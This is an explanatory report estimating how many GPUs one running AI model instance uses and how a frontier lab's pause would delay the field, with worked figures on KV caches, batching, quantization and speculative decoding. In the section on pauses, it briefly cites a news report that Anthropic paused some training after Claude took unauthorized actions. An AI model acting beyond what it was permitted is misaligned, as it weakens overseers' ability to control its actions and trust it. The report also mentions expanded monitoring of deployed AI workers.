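# GPUs per AI model instance, and the delay from a frontier lab's pause

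## What counts as an instance, a pause and a delay

Large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. "GPU" here includes other AI accelerators, such as Google's TPUs. A few companies, usually called labs, build the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Labs use GPUs both to make new models and to run existing ones.

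Forecasters and policy researchers try to estimate how many GPUs a single running copy of a model occupies, and whether that number could fall a hundredfold or more. They also try to estimate how much later the most advanced AI would arrive if the leading lab stopped work for a time and its competitors carried on. As usually phrased, neither question has a single answer, because "instance", "pause" and "delay" can each mean several different things.

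### How a finished model runs

A language model consists mainly of its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the weights according to how well the model predicts what comes next. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model attempts tasks and software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Inference means running the trained model with its weights fixed. Training and inference both process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

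To run, a model needs its weights in GPU memory, and a large model does not fit on one chip. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At four bits per weight, the weights take up only 500 gigabytes of the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory.

A request then goes through two stages. In prefill, the GPUs process the whole input in parallel and store intermediate results for every token in the KV cache (for "keys and values"), so that they don't have to recompute those results at each later step. In decode, they generate the output one token at a time, reading the weights and the cache again for each one. All conversations share the weights, but each needs its own KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. For Kimi, whose design compresses the cache,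 8,000 tokens of input take about 280 megabytes. At the same rate, 128,000 tokens would take about 4.5 gigabytes.

Decode lets one loaded model serve many users at once. The rack takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, whether the pass produces a hundred tokens or several hundred. Operators therefore batch conversations, so that a single pass over the weights generates the next token for all of them. On Epoch's figures, generating 1,000 tokens per user takes about 918 milliseconds for 100 users and about 1,068 for 400, which is four times the output for 16% more time. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, adding users stops improving efficiency at about 870 users, because arithmetic rather than memory traffic then limits speed. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, that happens at about 130 users.

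These figures are theoretical. When Epoch fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs on real hardware, its estimate of the rack's output fell by roughly a third, to about 400,000 tokens a second. An operator can also serve more than 870 users, but each then gets slower output.

### Replicas and streams

In that rack, "instance" can mean a replica or a stream. A replica is one complete copy of the weights, loaded on a group of GPUs. A stream is one conversation that a replica serves, or one agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps). The replica in Epoch's case fills 72 GPUs. Sharing them among 870 streams gives about a twelfth of a GPU per stream, and sharing them among 130 streams, with the longer inputs, gives a little over half a GPU. Each of these figures is a defensible count of the GPUs that an instance of Kimi K2.6 needs, and the largest is 870 times the smallest.

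Writers use both senses, often without saying which. An Epoch AI article on models that are trained once and deployed many times puts training at tens of thousands of GPUs and each "instance" at only a few dozen, so "instance" there must mean a replica. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog uses the same sense, guessing that GPT-4 trained on about 10,000 GPUs but could run on about eight. But the forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* claims that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of concurrent instances. A training cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs could not hold millions of replicas at a few dozen GPUs each, so the claim must be about streams.

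Such claims divide a chip's throughput by the speed each stream needs. If a chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and a stream needs 40, the chip can carry 50 streams, and 24,000 chips can carry 1.2 million. This calculation ignores the KV cache. Each agent with a long history needs its own large cache, so the chips may run out of memory well before they reach 1.2 million streams.

A count of streams must also specify the speed of each stream. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, some of them 200 turns long, with an average input of roughly 27,000 tokens. It raises the number of simultaneous agents until the hardware misses a target. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for each agent, and the same machine supports more agents at 20 tokens a second than at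 180. Two estimates of GPUs per stream can therefore differ only because they use different speeds.

(Cloud companies also call the machine a customer rents an instance, as Baseten's *3.3 Instances* does. That usage has nothing to do with how many copies of a model are running.)

### Frontier, lead, pause and delay

The frontier is the highest capability any lab has reached by a given date, whether or not the lab has released the model. For example, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, reports that the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Mythos counted towards the frontier during those months, although the general public could not use it.

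A lead is the time the next lab would need, at its current speed, to reach the leader's present capability. It is separate from commercial position, because a lab can lose customers while its best model stays just as far ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written about both. He has described giving up part of a "several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him on giving up chunks of a "commercial lead".

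A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to a named activity. The activity may be pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use of a model or its release, and the others can continue while one is paused. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing some training and slowing some releases, but that neither was stopping. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported Anthropic's later decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. This pause is also limited, because smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The length of such a pause is hard to verify because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original start date.

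A delay is how much later the frontier reaches a given capability than it would have without the pause. One lab's pause can therefore differ in length from the delay to the whole field. Suppose that labs A and B are both on course to reach some level of capability on 1 March. If lab A pauses for six weeks, it gets there on 12 April, but lab B still gets there on 1 March, so the frontier is not delayed. If lab B had been due on 29 March instead, the frontier would have slipped by four weeks, provided that B kept to its old speed. Amodei says in the WPXI report that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the example is plausible.

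The delay also depends on when it is measured. After it resumes, lab A may recover some of the lost time, for instance because it spent the six weeks preparing experiments or because faster chips arrived. The share it recovers is its catch-up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the same issue about legal limits on training. It says that lifting them leads to a burst of rapid progress only if the lifting is sudden and progress can largely return to where it would otherwise have been. A lab that is six weeks late in April could be two weeks late by December, so either figure would be misleading without its date.

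### Why the two estimates belong together

Chips per stream determine how many AI workers a lab has:

number of streams = chips available for inference ÷ chips per stream

The relevant chips are those the lab uses, which may belong to a cloud company. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* separates use from ownership for this reason, and measures both in H100-equivalents, a common unit based on Nvidia's H100 GPU.

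A stream may do more or less work than a person, so converting streams into workers takes another step. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* did this for OpenAI in 2025. The estimate starts from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which about 44%, or 480,000, went to inference. Epoch used the computing power of those chips and usage statistics to arrive at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces the equivalent of 240,000 tokens, so by that measure OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a model often uses many more tokens than a person on the same job. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

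Epoch's combined median was 7 million worker equivalents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the chips by those figures gives about 1/15 of an H100 per worker at the median, and a range from a little over one H100 to 1/600 of one across the interval. These are equivalents only on tasks that AI could already do, so AI could not have taken over 7 million people's whole jobs.

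Speed also complicates the count. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading lab will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Measured in hours of thought, they would be equivalent to 50 million people.

Both the labs' computing capacity and the number of chips needed per stream are changing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites outside forecasts that imply OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity will grow roughly fourfold during 2026. The number of chips per stream depends on the model. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

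When training halts, the existing weights stay loaded and these AI workers keep running. In August 2026, while OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold, *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company's expanded monitoring added about 20% to the inference computing it covered. That extra computing was used to monitor AI workers that were still running.

Halting training can increase the number of model instances running, since the freed chips can be used for inference instead. The essay *Counting AGIs* quotes Amodei as saying that the resources used to train a model can later run "millions of instances" of it. By Epoch's 2025 breakdown, 56% of OpenAI's chips were doing something other than inference. Switching them all to inference would have multiplied the number of instances by about 2.3, but halting one training run would free only some of those chips.

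This affects the length of a delay because some of the workers do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's development work moved from people writing code by hand, to chatbots that supplied short snippets, to agents that write and edit entire files. A lab that stops pretraining but keeps its agents on research may be delayed by less than the length of the pause. How much less depends on how much extra copies add to research output. In Epoch's simplest model, output doubles whenever the number of copies doubles. A more recent Epoch report argues that progress may hit a limit even with millions of virtual researchers, because somebody has to divide up their work and combine the results. That seems more realistic for research, where one result often has to wait for another.

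A lab can also pause the workers and let training continue. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

### Putting the questions so that they have answers

Whether GPUs per instance could fall a hundredfold depends on what stays constant. An operator might serve the same weights more efficiently, or replace them with a smaller model of equal ability. If the comparison is with the best model of the day, that model may grow fast enough to cancel the savings. GPUs also change. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips has the same 72 GPUs as the GB200 rack but about 50% more computing power and memory, so a falling count may only reflect more powerful chips. To make the question answerable, one could ask whether a model that matches a named 2026 model on named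 tests, at the same speed and text length, will need a hundredth of the hardware per stream by a stated year, counted in 2026 GPUs.

People tend to ask the other question, about delay, the way a June 2026 forum post does. The post, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, disputes Anthropic's argument that less cautious competitors make it impossible to pause alone. "Would it matter?" has no numerical answer. Getting one requires naming the lab, the activity and the number of weeks, and asking how much later a stated capability is reached by the lab that paused, by the first lab anywhere in the world, or by the first lab to sell such a model. For lab A and lab B in March, the delay is either six weeks or zero, depending on which of these is meant. The capability has to be specific because there is much less time to catch up before a model due two months after the pause than before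 one due two years after it.

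## Counting the GPUs one instance uses today

The number of GPUs per stream depends on the size of the model, the memory and speed of the chip, and how much text each stream holds and how fast it writes. Companies that release a model's weights for anyone to run usually publish its size as well. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is a recent example. Mistral (2026) lists it at 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token, with a limit of a million tokens of text at once. (Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, which covers an October preview, gives 49 to 52 billion active.)

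### The smallest replica

The memory for the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, Large 4 takes up 1,050 GB. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, and 1,050 ÷ 80 is 13.1, so the weights need 14 H100s. They would fit on six of the newer B200s, which have 192 GB each. Kimi K3, the largest model in the Tom's Hardware comparison at 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 15 B200s.

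All of Large 4's weights have to stay in memory, even though the model uses only about 5% of them for any one token. It is a mixture of experts with 128 specialised sub-networks, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that only four of them, plus one shared expert, work at each step. The next token may need a different four, so the operator can't leave any out. Using fewer parameters per token reduces the arithmetic, but the memory needed still depends on the total number of parameters.

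Real replicas are usually a bit larger than the minimum, because servers tend to hold eight GPUs and the streams need memory too. According to news.at, every example in Large 4's documentation runs on eight GPUs. The previous model has 675 billion parameters. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the open-source vLLM project to running that model with its software, specifies eight H200s at 8 bits, though five of those 141 GB chips would have held the weights.

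Lower precision makes the replica smaller. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral asks for four B200s or B300s to run a 4-bit version of about 610 GB. Still smaller versions exist, and Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that Large 4 runs at about 15 tokens a second on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory. That computer holds a complete replica but would serve hundreds of users poorly.

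The rest of this example uses eight B200s and 8-bit weights. Together the chips have 1,536 GB of memory, which leaves 486 GB for KV caches once the weights are loaded.

### How many streams fit

The cache for one stream is the cache per token times the number of tokens in the stream's cache. The cache per token differs about tenfold between designs. Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 KB per token, according to Epoch AI's figures. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives about 60 KB for DeepSeek-V3 and 360 KB for Mistral Large 2, an older model that doesn't compress its cache the same way. Mistral's product page doesn't list the figure for Large 4, so it makes sense to try both ends of the range.

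At 35 KB per token, the 486 GB of free memory holds about 1,700 streams of 8,000 tokens or 108 streams of 128,000 tokens. At 360 KB per token, it holds 168 of the shorter streams or 10 of the longer ones.

Fitting in memory isn't enough, since each stream also has to run at a useful speed. The time per token is roughly the longer of two times: the time to move the data and the time to do the arithmetic. (GPUs can do both at once, so the shorter one mostly disappears.)

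Eight B200s can read about 64 terabytes a second from memory. Reading the weights takes 16.4 milliseconds, and reading the caches takes additional time. When caches fill all the remaining memory, each pass reads the full 1,536 GB, which takes 24 milliseconds. Every stream then gets about 42 tokens a second, whether the memory holds a thousand short caches or a dozen long ones. Erdil finds almost the same limit for the H100, which has less memory but reads it more slowly.

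A very small batch reads fewer of the weights because it doesn't use all the experts. By Erdil's formula, which assumes that tokens are routed to experts at random, 100 streams together use about 96% of Large 4's experts in each pass. Any busy replica therefore reads nearly all the weights.

Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 104 billion operations. Eight B200s can do about 40 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic to generate one token takes 2.6 microseconds per stream. This almost never slows the output, but processing the input can. A request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output needs about 23 milliseconds of the whole server's arithmetic. At 40 tokens a second, the output takes 25 seconds, and in that time the server can do the arithmetic for about 1,070 such requests, although the server's memory would hold more.

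Operators keep the cache between turns so that the server doesn't have to process an agent's whole history again at every turn, which would take far more arithmetic when the history is long. They also charge less for cached input. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens of new input and $0.07 per million tokens of cached input.

The last step is to divide the eight GPUs by the number of streams. The table shows the results for streams that run at about 40 tokens a second, assuming that the two longer kinds reuse their caches.

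| Text held by each stream | Small cache (35 KB per token) | Large cache (360 KB per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,070 streams, 0.0075 GPU each | 168 streams, 0.05 GPU each |
| 128,000 tokens | 108 streams, 0.07 GPU each | 10 streams, 0.8 GPU each |
| 1 million tokens | 13 streams, 0.6 GPU each | 1 stream, 8 GPUs |

The same model running on the same eight GPUs needs anywhere from less than a hundredth of a GPU to all eight per stream, depending only on the length of the text and the design of the cache.

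These are ideal figures. Epoch AI's fit to benchmark runs implies that the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and that each pass took a further 5 milliseconds. If the same losses apply to Large 4, which is only a rough assumption, a pass takes about 60 milliseconds, not counting the time to read caches. At one token per pass, each stream could produce at most 17 tokens a second.

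Operators address this with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch estimates that this triples the output of the decode stage. With three tokens per pass, the server can again reach 40 tokens a second, but with roughly 40% fewer streams. It can then run about 700 short streams, 64 with 128,000 tokens each or 8 with a million each, if the cache is small. These use 0.011, 0.125 and 1 GPU per stream, respectively.

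### Why faster output takes more GPUs

GPUs per stream can also be written as a product:

GPUs per stream = GPU-seconds per token × tokens per second

The number of GPUs a stream needs grows much faster than its speed. Doubling the speed would take twice the GPUs even if each token took the same GPU time, and in practice each token takes more GPU time as the speed goes up.

Erdil models why. The obvious way to speed up a model is to split its weights over more GPUs, so that each has less to read. But the GPUs have to combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and this takes longer when more of them take part. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the summary of Erdil's paper, divides the time per token into arithmetic, reading memory, sending data between chips, and fixed delays such as starting each operation. It concludes that the delays in communication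 matter most for fast output. In the simplest version of the model that includes them,

time per token = c × (√N − 1) + W ÷ (N × b)

where N is the number of GPUs, W the size of the weights in bytes, b the memory bandwidth of one GPU, and c a communication delay that grows with the number of layers.

For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, c is about 0.64 milliseconds on H100s. Eight GPUs then give about 150 tokens a second, and 26 give 234. Adding more GPUs eventually slows the stream, to about 160 tokens a second with 100 GPUs, because the extra communication takes more time than the extra chips save.

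The formula also shows why large models are slower. At the best number of GPUs, the time per token grows with the cube root of the size of the weights and with the two-thirds power of the number of layers. Since larger models tend to have more layers, the time per token grows with roughly the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well: the shortest times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The rule applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. A mixture of experts can be faster than its total size suggests.

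Erdil's full model also accounts for long texts, mixtures of experts and limits on how much data chips can exchange. The table shows some of its results for short texts on H100s, with speculative decoding. The middle column shows the setup that suits customers who value speed about as much as market data suggest they do. The last column shows the fastest possible setup, which serves a single stream.

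| Model | Efficient setup | Fastest setup |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.05 GPU per stream, 107 tokens a second | 24 GPUs, 189 tokens a second |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.14 GPU per stream, 61 tokens a second | 48 GPUs, 122 tokens a second |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.22 GPU per stream, 116 tokens a second | 14 GPUs, 215 tokens a second |
| GPT-4 | 0.47 GPU per stream, 61 tokens a second | 460 GPUs, 106 tokens a second |

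In each case, the stream runs at most twice as fast but uses between 64 and almost 1,000 times as many GPUs. Nobody would normally pay for the extreme setup, but the table shows how many more GPUs it takes to gain a little speed near the limit.

Companies do sell milder versions. *InferenceX Articles*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs the open benchmark InferenceX, describes the premium-priced "fast modes" of 2026. Two of them, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro UltraSpeed and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 HighSpeed, use software called TileRT. Ordinary software runs a model as thousands of small GPU programs, one after another. TileRT combines them into one program that runs continuously, which removes much of the delay between steps.

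TileRT produced 340 tokens a second on eight B200s with 8,000 tokens of input, compared with 114 for the best previous result at the same 8-bit precision. But each group of eight GPUs handles only one request at a time, so a stream uses all eight, plus a share of the separate GPUs that process the input. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, TileRT could have produced about 1,500 tokens a second, which supports Erdil's view that delays limit the fastest streams more than bandwidth does.

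### What the benchmarks show

In one set of InferenceX runs, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Since speed rose about tenfold and output per GPU fell about thirtyfold, the formula above gives a roughly 300-fold increase in GPUs per stream. Erdil's trade-off is therefore at least as steep on real hardware, and it starts at speeds that people use.

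SemiAnalysis also replayed recorded coding sessions on Kimi K3, with a median of 142,000 input tokens per turn and 65 turns per session. The model needs more memory than a single server of eight B200s has, but it fits on eight B300s. Once the weights are loaded, the eight B300s have room to cache about 3.25 million tokens.

Dividing memory by the median cache size implies that 23 sessions should fit, but in the test, total output stopped rising at eight. Beyond that, the server kept discarding caches that it soon needed again, and the share of input it could reuse fell below 10%, when 95% should have been possible. The median is probably misleading here because a few very long sessions can take up most of the memory. The result is about one B300 per agent. SemiAnalysis ran this test within days of the model's release, and better software may well improve the figure, but dividing memory by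 the median cache can overestimate the number of sessions that fit by a factor of three.

The averages are far lower for ordinary requests. Epoch AI scaled its corrected model up to all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumed the chips all ran Kimi K2.6 and that users want at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing Epoch's totals by that speed gives the number of streams.

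| Input per request | Output of all the chips, tokens a second | Streams at 35 tokens a second | GPUs per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 0.006 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 0.02 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 0.24 |

The first row is close to the figure for Large 4, which is reassuring, although both counts use Epoch's corrections. The last row is about twice the corrected figure for Large 4. Epoch treats every request as a single turn, so the chips process all 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 tokens of output. An agent that reuses its cache avoids most of that work. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis now uses for testing, a server could in theory reuse a median of 99% of the input.

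These totals are large compared with current use for short requests, but not for long ones. Epoch estimates that demand is between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second and is growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity grows about 3.4-fold. It calls the demand figures highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are.

### Closed models

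OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models. Outsiders also don't know the weight precision, the cache design or the number of streams in a batch. Erdil's figures for GPT-4 rely on an unofficial 2023 description of the model. For newer closed models, an estimate has to start from prices.

Epoch AI uses prices to estimate the relative sizes of models. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens from its developer. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much, and GPT-5.4 mini costs about the same as Kimi. Epoch guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Kimi's developer sells nearly at cost. On those assumptions, GPT-5.5 is much larger than Kimi, which has a trillion parameters, and GPT-5.4 mini is probably smaller than Kimi.

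The same prices give a rough ceiling on GPUs per stream. GPT-5.5 produces 30 to 35 tokens a second, so an hour of continuous output costs a customer about $3.50. If half of that is margin, OpenAI can spend at most $1.75 on chips. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for an H100, that pays for a little less than one H100 per stream. (This covers only the output, because customers pay for input separately.)

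The true number could be well below the ceiling. At Mistral's prices for Large 4, an hour of output at 40 tokens a second, with 8,000 tokens of new input for every 1,000 of output, costs about $1.10. The corrected count puts about 87 such streams on each B200, so each chip would earn almost $100 an hour. A B200 costs more to rent than an H100, but far less than that. Mistral's margin may explain the gap, but it seems more likely that a typical GPU serves far fewer streams than the count allows, because requests are longer than assumed or the chips are often idle.

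A closed frontier model plausibly uses between 0.01 and 1 GPU per stream at ordinary speeds and moderate text lengths. Long-running agents could need more than one. The size of a replica is even less certain, because prices depend on the cost of producing a token, not on how many chips work together to produce it.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to count a whole replica as one stream. It usually shows up as a figure such as 8 or 72 GPUs "per instance" with no speed or text length given. For Large 4 with short texts, this inflates the GPU count per instance about a thousandfold. It makes no difference for TileRT, where one stream occupies the whole server.

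People also mistakenly divide a chip's highest output by the speed of a fast stream, when both figures should come from the same run. In the InferenceX runs, the highest output is 5,900 tokens a second per GPU and a fast stream runs at 260, which suggests that one GPU can carry 23 fast streams. But when streams run at that speed, each GPU produces only 200 tokens a second in total, which isn't enough for one stream.

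Some published throughput totals include input tokens, which take much less compute to process than output tokens. SemiAnalysis gives one GB300 result as about 240 tokens a second per GPU, with 12 requests running at 154 tokens a second each. Those requests produce about 1,850 output tokens a second, which would imply fewer than eight GPUs if the 240 counted only output. If it also includes the 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, the result implies about 69 GPUs, close to the 72 in a full rack. Mistaking the 240 for output alone would then overstate each GPU's output by a factor of nine.

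Estimates of how many agents a lab could run often leave out the length of the text. Benchmarks with 1,000 or 8,000 tokens of input are still common, but the median turn in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions has about 140,000. Large 4 needs 10 to 16 times as many GPUs per stream at 128,000 tokens as at 8,000, depending on the cache.

Idle time is harder to spot because it doesn't appear in a benchmark that keeps every chip busy. An agent waiting for a test to finish generates no tokens, but its cache still takes up memory unless the operator moves it elsewhere. Demand also varies over the day. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Multiplying a chip's peak output per second by the 86,400 seconds in a day therefore overstates its daily output. If the chips are busy half the time on average, the lab needs twice as many GPUs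 as it would if they were always busy.

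## Cutting the GPUs a finished model needs

An operator can change how a trained model runs without changing what it has learned. Some methods shrink the replica so that it fits on fewer GPUs. Others keep the replica the same size or enlarge it, but let it handle more streams, so that each stream uses a smaller share of the GPUs. Shrinking the replica does not always reduce the share per stream, and the number of AI workers a lab can run depends on that share.

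The example below again uses Mistral Large 4 on eight B200s, with 8-bit weights, the small cache and the losses seen on real hardware. At 40 tokens a second, it needed 0.011 GPU per stream with 8,000 tokens of text and 0.125 GPU per stream with 128,000 tokens.

### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization means storing each number in fewer bits. NVIDIA describes quantizing Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, to a 4-bit format called NVFP4. Apart from the sign, the format has only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The software therefore splits the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale. If the largest weight in a block is 0.6, the scale can be 0.1, and a weight of 0.27 becomes 3 × 0.1, or 0.3. But if the block also contains a weight of 6, the scale has to rise to 1, and every weight below 0.25 becomes zero. Much of the work of quantizing a model is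 choosing scales that avoid this.

Nemotron shrank from 1,121 GB at 16 bits to 352 GB, a factor of 3.2. The factor is less than 4 because only the routed experts went down to 4 bits. Other layers lose more accuracy when compressed, so they stayed at 8 or 16 bits. Large 4 shrinks less, from 1,050 GB to 610 GB (a factor of 1.7), because it starts at 8 bits.

Quantization shrinks the replica and can also shrink the GPU share per stream, but doing both at once is hard. At 4 bits, Large 4 fits on four B200s instead of eight. Those four GPUs have only 158 GB left for caches, and with half the memory bandwidth, they spend most of each pass reading weights. By the same method as before, they can serve about 14 streams of 128,000 tokens at 0.29 GPU each, more than twice the original figure. If the operator keeps all eight GPUs, the 4-bit model can serve about 164 such streams at 0.05 GPU each.

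Older chips benefit less. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so the software stores the weights in 4 bits and calculates in 16 bits. This saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run the format, reports that the 4-bit Nemotron matches the original on nearly every benchmark. Mistral AI is more cautious. Its model card for a 4-bit version of Large 4's predecessor, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, warns that performance drops on texts longer than about 64,000 tokens and recommends the 8-bit weights for them. It also mentions a slight loss on images. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* gives the same warning about long texts for a 2026 model. Agents' texts often run well past 100,000 tokens, so their streams are the most likely to lose performance.

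Models can be compressed below 4 bits per weight. Unsloth, a company that compresses open models, has reduced Mistral's Large 4 to between 302 and 378 GB in its 2-bit versions and to 233 GB in its 1-bit version, though nobody has published measurements of how this affects quality. The "1-bit" version averages about 1.8 bits per weight because some layers keep more. An 8-bit version would be about 4.5 times as large, and there is little room to compress the model further.

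### Removing weights or using only some

Pruning deletes the weights that contribute least. In *AI*, an overview of inference methods, Gschwind distinguishes deleting single weights from deleting whole neurons or channels. Deleting single weights leaves zeros scattered through the matrix, which ordinary GPUs can't process much faster. Deleting whole neurons or channels leaves a smaller, dense model that runs faster and takes up less memory, so both the replica and the GPU share per stream shrink.

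Gschwind gives the example of Minitron, for which researchers cut a model of 15 billion parameters down to 8 billion, a reduction of about 1.9 times, and to 4 billion. They had to retrain the pruned models, using the original as a teacher, to recover the lost quality. The results cover models of up to 15 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about a model 70 times as large. It is also debatable whether a model is still the same finished model after so much retraining.

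A mixture of experts, like Large 4, is a less drastic alternative because it deletes nothing. DeepSeek R1, an open model, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. In each expert layer, a small router scores 256 experts and sends the token to eight of them. The model does about one-eighteenth as much arithmetic per token as a dense model of the same size.

The memory doesn't fall, because different tokens need different experts. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, February 2026), a report on SemiAnalysis's benchmark, shows that four streams use at most 32 of R1's 256 experts in a layer, while 32 streams use 50–60% of them.

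Developers also choose this design before training, so an operator can't apply it afterwards. The open models in the Tom's Hardware comparison all use it, with 3% to 6% of their weights active per token, so any GPU count for these models already includes its savings.

### Smaller caches and larger batches

Compressing the KV cache leaves the replica unchanged but reduces the share per stream, especially for long texts. The size of the cache per token is

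2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. Most of the possible savings come from the design. A model can let several attention heads share the same keys and values, or store one short vector from which it reconstructs them for all heads. This is the main reason why the caches of the models in the last section differed tenfold.

An operator can still shrink a finished model's cache by storing each number in fewer bytes. NVIDIA halved Nemotron's cache by going from 16 to 8 bits per number. Gschwind also describes discarding the entries for tokens that seem unimportant, and projecting the cache into fewer dimensions after training. These methods lose information about the text, and a discarded entry is a problem if the model needs it a hundred turns later. Moving an idle agent's cache to slower memory outside the GPU loses nothing, but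 the agent has to wait for the cache to load back.

Larger batches also lower the cost per token without changing the replica. Modern software uses continuous batching, which immediately replaces each finished request with a new one. Older systems waited for the slowest request in a batch to finish before starting the next batch.

Larger batches save GPUs but slow each user's stream. Patel and colleagues put the cost of running R1 on B200s at $0.56 per million output tokens when each user gets 50 tokens a second, and about $4 at 125. Slowing the streams from 125 to 50 therefore cuts the GPU time per token about sevenfold. Each stream also needs fewer tokens per second, so GPUs per stream fall by a factor of about 18. Anthropic sells the opposite trade as "fast mode" for Opus 4.6, at roughly 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. This method can't save GPUs at a fixed speed, because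 the batch is already as large as that speed allows.

### Splitting reading from writing

Arithmetic speed limits prefill (reading the input), while memory bandwidth usually limits decode (writing the output). When both run on the same GPUs, each long input delays the outputs already being written. Operators can reduce the delay by processing the input in small pieces, but the two stages still compete for the GPUs.

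Disaggregated serving gives prefill and decode their own GPUs. The operator can then tune each stage separately and match its number of GPUs to the work. In the benchmark's runs with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the setups with the highest throughput used, for example, four prefill groups for each decode group. The fastest setups instead used one prefill group for three or four decode groups.

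This method needs at least two copies of the weights, one for each stage, so it makes the smallest possible installation larger without shrinking the replica. The cache also has to move from one group to the other before the first word of output. R1's cache takes up about 500 MB for 8,192 tokens. At the same rate, 128,000 tokens would take about 8 GB, which a network connection of 50 to 100 GB a second would move in roughly 80 to 160 milliseconds.

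Patel and colleagues found that splitting the stages raised output per GPU at almost every speed on Nvidia's chips. On AMD's MI355X it helped only with slow streams and large batches, and with 4-bit weights it made the faster streams worse, which they attribute to immature software. The tests on 72-GPU racks also split the stages, so the gain from splitting is hard to separate from the gain from the racks.

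### Several tokens per pass

Speculative decoding lowers each stream's share of the GPUs by getting several tokens from each pass of the large model. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model accepts the proposals up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own token, and drafting resumes from there.

If each proposed token is right with probability *a*, and the draft model proposes *n* at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

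(1 − *a*ⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With three proposals and an 80% chance for each, this gives 2.95. Epoch AI's assumption of a threefold gain is therefore reasonable, as long as drafting takes little time.

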